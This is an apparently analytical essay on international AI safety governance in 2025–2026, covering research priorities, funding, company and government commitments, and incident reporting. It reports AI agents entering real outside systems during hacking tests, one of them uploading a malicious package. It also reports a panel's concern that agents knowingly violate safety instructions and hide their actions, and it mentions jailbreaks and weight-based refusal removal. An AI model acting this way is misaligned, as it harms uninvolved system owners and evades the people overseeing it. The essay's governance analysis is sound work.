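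The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report often agree, but they are not independent of each other. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. Both also draw on much the same research. Their agreement shows that experts from many countries can accept the findings, which is useful in negotiations, but it adds little evidence that the findings are correct.

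### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has organised two meetings to decide what researchers should work on next. The first was partly a response to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, whose declaration experts had criticised as empty. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left the mistaken impression that people disagreed about AI safety.

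*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft that a committee of eight wrote from existing lists of research problems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's institute. Over 100 participants then commented in writing and in person, and the committee kept the points with broad support. This method is good at finding common ground, but it is unlikely to produce a priority that nobody had proposed before.

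Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the document after a second meeting, with a steering committee of 14.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Large Western developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Large Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
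| Research areas | Assessing risk, developing safer systems, controlling them after release | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Advice on managing agents | No separate report | Companion report with ten principles |

The most important change in membership is the addition of Chinese companies, since neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the network of government institutes includes China. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese open-weight developers, are on neither list of contributors. Having an employee on the list also doesn't commit a company to anything.

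The new fourth area, societal resilience, covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as repairing vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The authors added it because harmful incidents had multiplied and safeguards kept failing. They cite a competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts, but the total shows that the systems had many flaws. The authors also report that developers have made safeguards much harder to break.

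Open-weight models got more attention too, because by common benchmarks they were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Researchers have had some success making them safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. In one experiment, a model trained without text on biological hazards was over ten times as resistant to retraining on that subject as models protected after training. "Unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge already in a model, has done worse. The best methods withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining.

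### Were the incidents preventable?

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in their summary that existing methods could have prevented "many" recent AI incidents. In the body of the report, they write only that "some" were "likely" preventable. They neither list nor count the incidents, so they don't give enough support for the stronger claim. The right safeguard is also easier to identify after an accident than before.

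The weaker version is convincing for certain harms. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to "undress" people in photographs, so a commercial service that does it has probably neglected a known safeguard. The authors say the science of preventing such abuse is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is adoption. They conclude that market incentives alone were too weak to prevent some prominent incidents, even though researchers had known the remedies for years.

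Whether money should go to research or adoption depends on the harm. Let *a* be the share of potential incidents in which the developer applies the best existing method, and *e* the share of those that the method prevents. The share of all potential incidents prevented is then

*a* × *e*

Suppose half of developers apply a filter against sexual abuse images that works 80 per cent of the time, preventing 40 per cent of incidents. Raising adoption to 90 per cent would prevent 72 per cent, while improving the filter to 90 per cent would prevent only 45 per cent. Now suppose half of open-weight developers use a protection against weapons misuse that works 10 per cent of the time, preventing 5 per cent of incidents. Raising adoption to 90 per cent would prevent 9 per cent, while making the protection work half the time would prevent 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but improving whichever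 is lower, adoption or effectiveness, generally prevents more incidents.

A single incident can call for both. The UN panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face break-in was that OpenAI had failed to adopt basic cybersecurity in its tests. Its more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to develop goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better cybersecurity might have contained these agents, but it would not have changed their goals, and the panel doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand and plan around them.

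A research agenda can do little about adoption. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge this and call for stronger incentives and accountability, although they exclude policy research from their scope. They also want governments to require developers to report more, because outside researchers can't study why a company left out a safeguard unless they know it did.

### What rivals can safely share

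Both editions of the Consensus aim to identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without losing much. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but exchange safety information. For AI, these areas include certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways to verify that others are keeping their promises, according to Song and colleagues, who draw on an analysis by Bucknall and colleagues.

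The 2026 edition adds filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data. No honest developer wants this material, and a filter is easy to share. But the examples used to build it amount to a collection of dangerous texts, so developers could share the finished filter and keep the examples secure.

Verification could be even more valuable between hostile states. A chip could certify what kind of computation it was running without revealing the model, so one country could check whether another was complying with a limit on training. Researchers still have to make such mechanisms efficient and build them into data centres.

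Some safety research is much harder to share, including tests with dangerous questions and "scalable oversight", which uses weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that a developer could use scalable oversight to build models that humans can no longer reliably monitor on their own.

Commercial value also affects which safety research developers are willing to share. A developer loses little by giving a rival a filter that blocks weapons instructions. A technique that stops agents from making costly mistakes could win the rival many customers, because doubts about reliability are one of the main obstacles to sales. Developers may therefore be least willing to share the safety research that businesses most want. They do share some of it, though. The companion report on agents draws on frontier developers' accounts of their own practices.

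Chinese and Western scientists also meet in a smaller forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023. Its participants go further than the Consensus by issuing joint policy statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. That September in Venice they called for international funds for safety and verification research. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, all leading figures in the Dialogues, sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Consensus. The statements are not binding, but they give officials on both sides a text that respected scientists from their own country have already accepted.

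### Money for the priorities

The largest pooled fund with published figures is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute started in July 2025 with over £15 million. It pays for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners raised the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Government bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. No Chinese organisation is among the funders.

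The fund received over 800 applications from 42 countries and supported 60 projects, or about one in 13. The number of applications is good evidence that researchers could have used more money, although some of the rejected proposals were presumably poor. Grants averaged £450,000, for a total of £27 million, which is 0.027 per cent of £100 billion. AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. This comparison excludes companies' own safety research, on which they probably spend far more than £27 million but which they don't have to share.

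UK AISI had promised to open another funding round in the summer of 2026. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily hire people to work on a five-year problem when the main joint fund may run only once.

Other funding pools are smaller, or less is public about their size. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, announced grants in November 2024 and December 2025 and is reserving its remaining money for narrow, urgent projects, according to a listing by Granted AI. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's research agency ARIA and others invited proposals in June 2026 on the safety of many AI agents working together.

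None of these funds was set up to carry out the Singapore Consensus. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed "offers of funding" for research prioritised through it, but did not name the donors or the amounts. One modest scheme, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, does cross the political divide. It offered researchers three months in Singapore from September 2026, with up to $30,000 of computing per project and mentors from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan.

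### Slow, vague or ignored?

An annual report on AI dates quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If *d* is the doubling time in months, the length grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

The International AI Safety Report stated in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person half an hour. In a year, that length would grow about 3.3 times if it doubled every seven months and 8 times if it doubled every four, reaching between 1.6 and 4 hours by February 2027. Short briefs are a sensible way to keep up. The UN panel's account of the Hugging Face incident came out only weeks after outside researchers had published their investigation, but a brief on one incident can't replace a review of the whole field.

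The charge of vagueness applies more to the Singapore Consensus than to the evidence reports. The 2026 edition covers 21 research topics, from training data to institutions for AI agents, without ranking them, and it acknowledges that contributors disagreed about how to rank them. A funder could cite it to justify almost any safety project. A new guide for policymakers helps somewhat by naming urgent work on each of several problems, such as cyberattacks and child safety, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the problems.

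These documents reach governments. At a roundtable in Singapore, experts briefed officials from several countries on the three research areas of the 2025 Consensus (MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*). The UN panel's first report informed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which all 193 UN member states were invited to attend (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gave every country the same evidence to work from, and he called for common methods of evaluating risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

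Briefings and speeches are weak evidence of influence, because officials can attend them without changing a law or a budget. The next edition of the Consensus could provide better evidence by reporting, for each of its 21 topics, who has funded work since the last edition and how much they spent.

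## Turning promises into common rules

A government that accepts the evidence on AI risk still has to decide what companies must do about it. Its first attempt is usually a promise so general that nothing would count as breaking it. The promise becomes a checkable duty once it specifies who must do what, by when, and how an outsider can verify it. Companies will take the duty more seriously if breaking it costs them money.

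### Outside testing at six stages

Most AI safety agreements since 2023 have included some form of outside testing for dangerous capabilities. This requirement is useful to track across agreements because small changes in wording make it much stronger or weaker.

The mildest form of international agreement is a declaration. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through "systems for safety testing". The declaration set no minimum standard for this testing, so a developer could have satisfied it by briefly testing its own model.

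Company commitments at least come from the organizations that would have to do the work. In July 2023, seven developers promised the US government "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They did not say how dangerous a test result would have to be before a company held a model back.

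In a published safety policy, a company lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, so outsiders can compare its conduct with the policy. But the company writes the policy itself. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, for example, provided for third-party tests when the company judged that a launch needed deeper testing and suitable testers were available.

Under a technical standard, the company no longer chooses the testing method. A good standard for testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would specify the tasks, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring closely enough for two testers to get similar results. In July 2026, the network of government institutes published a guide that is a step in this direction, although it leaves out red-teaming.

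A law can require developers to test their models without requiring them to use outside testers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", but a company's own staff may do this. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories promise to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. On outside evaluation, California's 2025 frontier AI law only requires large developers to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer can comply by disclosing that none were.

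At the last stage, an authority can impose penalties, and the company no longer picks the tester. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the European Commission can demand access to a model, fine a company that refuses, and test the model itself or have someone else do so.

### The summits and the Seoul commitments

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises of the series. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The American delegation went to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 to promote AI exports and "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*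 (2026).

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four joined later. Besides the large American developers, the 20 include Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and three Chinese companies: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Both were among 17 Chinese companies that made similar promises to a Chinese industry association in December 2024, according to Scott Singer's article for the Carnegie Endowment, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.

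The Seoul signatories promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model got too close. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to make somebody responsible for these commitments and to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

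The promise to stop was a considerable advance on 2023 because it attached a consequence to a bad test result. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a cautious company might have to stop at a level of risk that a careless one has declared tolerable.

The Seoul text is weaker on outside testing than the American promise of the year before. Companies should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. A company could therefore forgo independent testing if it gave an explanation. The softer wording may have helped attract signatories from so many countries, though there is no way to tell how many would have refused firmer wording.

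### Who kept the Seoul promises

Publishing a framework by a certain date is the easiest Seoul promise to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, lists 12 companies with published policies, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese companies, are not on the list. xAI published a draft in February 2025 but did not publish a finished version until August.

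A company that published on time may still have published very little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

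Low scores were likely because the standard came from industries with decades more practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do collectively. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 policies would have scored 52 per cent, well above the highest actual score. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to a lack of known methods.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their policies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, *TIME* reported. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments don't settle the dispute, because they require a risk assessment before release but set no date for publishing the results. Nobody has the job of ruling on complaints either.

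### The G7's questionnaire

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had begun that year. The code calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing". In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting system in which organisations describe how they follow the code. Its questionnaire covers seven subjects, including how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and tells the public about them.

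In April 2025, the OECD published the first set of answers, from twenty organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD does not verify the answers.

Self-reporting still has some value. When companies answer the same questions, readers can see that one describes its outside testers in detail while another avoids the question. A false answer also creates a public record that an employee or journalist could contradict. But a company with poor practices can decline to answer, leaving readers with nothing to compare when they most need the information.

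### Technical standards

The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how they assess risks, and how they review and correct their work. A company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets the standard. The certificate covers only the management system, so a certified company's models may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

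Standards have more force in Europe. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Until such a standard covers the most capable models, their developers can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The law states these duties broadly, so 13 independent experts wrote a code that explains them in more detail, with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

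In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments for models with systemic risk. A developer first writes a framework that sets the level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, adds safeguards, protects the weights from theft, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time the model reaches the market, the Commission's AI Office should have a report explaining that decision. The developer also promises to report serious incidents.

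Even this much detail leaves room for argument. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk, and divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a full legal analysis of what this means and a checklist for companies. This was sensible, because a company might otherwise give all four jobs to one person, who would then be checking their own work.

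Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus on whether they kept to the Code. Euronews reported that the first 26 signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral also signed, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and no Chinese company was on the list. Providers can still join, and signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

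The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Its main powers are to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before issuing an order, it normally talks to the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

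Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models carry systemic risk. More than 30 companies received one. Most had not been in informal contact with the office, Cornelißen reports, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. By 10 September, however, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

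The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall a model. Information requests are the mildest of its powers, so they are poor evidence of how it would use the others on a large American company. Recipients still face some risk, because the Commission can fine them for false or misleading answers.

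### The White House Accord

The American government chose to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had signed in Seoul.

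*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the two-page accord. Each company monitors its models during training and use to detect dangerous abilities and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

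Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The signatories did accept that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

The original text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*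 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December auditor requirement by signing a contract.

The auditor's task also differs from the outside testing that companies promised in 2023, which was of the systems themselves, before release. Under the accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as designed even if no outsider has ever tried to get the model to design a pathogen. A good auditor would probably want to try, and the accord allows for an "evaluator" who might, but it doesn't require either to do so.

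In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, points to a "giant loophole" by asking who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule that required them, but it is still a good question. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 must themselves meet another standard, ISO/IEC 42006. But a company that signed the accord can choose an evaluator with no such credentials, or one that badly needs the contract.

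American officials also test some models themselves. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). This arrangement is closer to the 2023 promise than the accord is. But in September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the administration to publish the framework for its reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). If the terms are secret, the public can't tell whether a company has kept to them.

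### The Paris Declaration

France brought governments and companies together again on 9 November 2026, this time to sign a joint text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments.

Policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluation, with shared methods for testing frontier models and managing their risks. NAAIMES will help make the results comparable. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public repository for them. This goes further than the eight points NAAIMES members agreed in February, which did not require anyone to publish anything.

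**Responsibility according to role.** Governments recognise that the law should make clear who answers for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They will also install ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use, which matters because several of the year's worst incidents happened before release. The signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", the removal of a model's refusals by editing its weights, but also the benefits of open development.

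**Information sharing and early warning.** All three groups will work on rapid alerts and a common way to classify incidents. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Researchers have no task of their own in the declaration and appear only as partners in the shared ones.

Two promises cover outside testing, in very different language. The signatories jointly promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. The AI Act supplies such standards in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but the promise may require almost nothing in a country without a law on frontier models. The developers separately promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already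 chooses its evaluators and sets their terms would not have to change much.

The official list of signatories on the Dutch government's page has nine states and nine companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An early report by Josh Scott (2026), *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, counted six countries and ten companies, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which could explain the extra states but not the missing company. The Dutch list is the better source because it names all 18 signatories.

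The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. Its enforcement is indeed weak. If the public repository appears, though, outsiders will at least be able to compare some test results with the companies' descriptions of their models.

### The instruments side by side

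| Instrument | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Set risk thresholds, publish a framework, stop if risk stays too high | No official body; outside researchers do | Criticism |
| Hiroshima reporting (2025) | Organisations that volunteer | Answer a public questionnaire | Readers; the OECD does not verify answers | Criticism |
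| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; signing the Code is optional | For systemic risk: test, reduce risks, secure the model, report to the AI Office | European Commission | Orders, withdrawal from the market, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety policy and follow it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
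| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, checking team, outside auditor, board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Nine states and nine companies | Shared evaluation, clearer responsibility, early warning | No body named | No penalty stated |

Under California's law, a company still writes its own safety policy, much as it promised to in Seoul, but the state can penalise it for breaking that policy. This makes an existing promise enforceable without requiring legislators to know which tests are best. The threat of penalties also gives companies a reason to promise less, so the method works only if somebody also sets a minimum standard.

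### Are voluntary rules good enough?

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary rules. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible AI in December 2026, about two months after negotiations began. By contrast, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Meanwhile, the models changed so much that legislators had to add those rules partway through. But two months is less impressive for a list of principles. The Code of Practice is a better example because it is detailed, took less than a year to write, and was already backed by a law.

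Promises can also cover developers in countries with no shared law. The Seoul commitments brought Chinese, Emirati, Korean and American developers into one agreement when no treaty was likely soon. The eight missing frameworks make that agreement less valuable, because a wide membership protects people only where the members keep their promises. Researchers and customers in those countries can still quote the commitments.

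The case for learning by experiment has the best evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first frontier safety policies in 2023 and 2024, when no official could have said what such a policy should contain. The Seoul signatories then adopted the idea, and the EU's Code and California's law turned versions of it into duties. A legislature that fixed the tests in 2021 would probably have chosen the wrong ones.

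Companies keep voluntary promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent. The study relied on public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well without disclosing how may have received a low score. Even so, a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure rivals.

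A company can also rewrite its promise when keeping it would hurt the business. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and judging that it would not raise overall risk much. Even with these conditions, a careless developer's release can give a more careful company grounds to relax its safeguards, which common rules are supposed to prevent.

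Companies also choose which rules to accept. Meta declined the European code, which was backed by a regulator, and signed an American accord that its own chief executive had reportedly drafted. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. That freedom is valuable for inventing better tests, but it's harder to see why a company needs to be free to skip a test that already works.

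Binding rules have a problem of their own, because a penalty deters only if it is large and likely enough. Let *p* be the chance that a company pays the fine, *F* the size of the fine, and *g* what the company gains by breaking the rule. On money alone, the fine deters when

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of €1.5 billion. If skipping a month of tests earned the company an extra €500 million, the fine would deter it only if the company had at least a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. A new regulator facing skilled lawyers seems unlikely to make the risk that high.

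The power to withdraw a model from a large market may be a stronger threat than the fine. If the same company earned 15 per cent of its revenue in the EU, losing all of that for six months would cost €3.75 billion, two and a half times the maximum fine. These figures are invented, and withdrawing one model would rarely cost a company all its European sales. The threat would also work on foreign developers that want European customers. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and users there could keep the copies they had already downloaded.

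## Warning one another about incidents

A regulator has to learn that something has gone wrong before it can order a dangerous model off the market. The developer usually knows first and may have reasons to keep quiet. The owner of a computer that the model has broken into may know about the intrusion but not that a model was responsible.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, mostly before any harm occurs. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage, often while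 the event is still going on.

If the developer of an agent that sells museum tickets tells other developers that the agent sometimes guesses passwords when it is locked out, that is information sharing. If the agent locks the museum's staff out of their own booking system, shutting it down and restoring the staff's access is response. Sending the regulator a formal account a few days later is reporting.

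A rule designed for one of these jobs can make another harder. The Forum warns that if telling a rival about a problem could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will tell their rivals less. It also points out that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the staff to act on the reports. It wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and minor events, because a broad legal definition of an incident would produce so many trivial reports that serious ones would be hard to find.

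The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions, but the worry about trivial reports is still sound. Suppose developers notice 1,000 odd events a month, of which five are serious, and a broad definition covers all five along with a tenth of the rest. The authority receives about 104 reports. If it can investigate only 20 and picks them at random, it will reach only about one of the serious events on average. A larger staff or a quick first sorting would solve this without requiring companies to report less.

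### An alert, step by step

Somebody has to detect the incident, judge how serious it is, decide to tell someone, and choose whom. The recipient then has to check the warning and act on it, and the public should eventually get an account. The hacking tests of 2026 are a good case for examining these steps because several companies had the same kind of accident within a few months.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar event, which CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September the Indian Express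 reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, had another case in June, when one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Detecting that a model has attacked systems outside a hacking test is unusually hard. An alarm that goes off whenever the model attacks a computer is useless, because the model is supposed to attack. The logs look normal except that some of the addresses belong to outsiders. The victim may notice first, but the attack will look like an ordinary intrusion, so they will have no reason to contact an AI company.

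Someone then has to classify the event, because the classification affects what other developers are warned about. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, and not only the result of a setup mistake, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Other developers can deal with a setup mistake by checking their test machines, but if models tend to explain away signs that a target is real, developers also have to change how they train them.

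An alert is most likely to stall at the decision to notify, since lawyers will want to know the cause before anyone signs anything. The Forum fairly objects to deadlines that assume a finished investigation, because they produce reports that are either late or unreliable. A sensible initial report would cover only which model and systems are involved, when the incident started and whether it has stopped, with an explanation able to follow weeks later.

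Choosing whom to warn is hard because different people need to know different things. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository's operator needed to remove it, anyone who had downloaded it needed to check their machines, and other AI developers needed to hear about the faulty test. Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum, whose sharing agreement covers "model autonomy", so they could share that last warning privately.

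The dates of the companies' public disclosures don't show whether the companies used it, or whether any regulator heard earlier. Australian officials could also have learned of the Australian case long before EconoTimes reported it, five months after the event. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records.

Verification can be slow, as it was for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. But a rival developer has a much easier job, because it only needs to check whether its own supposedly isolated machines can reach the internet, not whether Anthropic's account is right.

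A working alert system would have brought that check forward. If the first company to find the mistake had told the others the same day, they could have disconnected their test machines and searched old logs for outside addresses. This might have prevented later break-ins, and the victims of earlier ones would have heard sooner. How much time this would have saved depends on when Meta's and Google's tests took place and when each company found out. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July was itself a warning of sorts, and it may have prompted the others to look.

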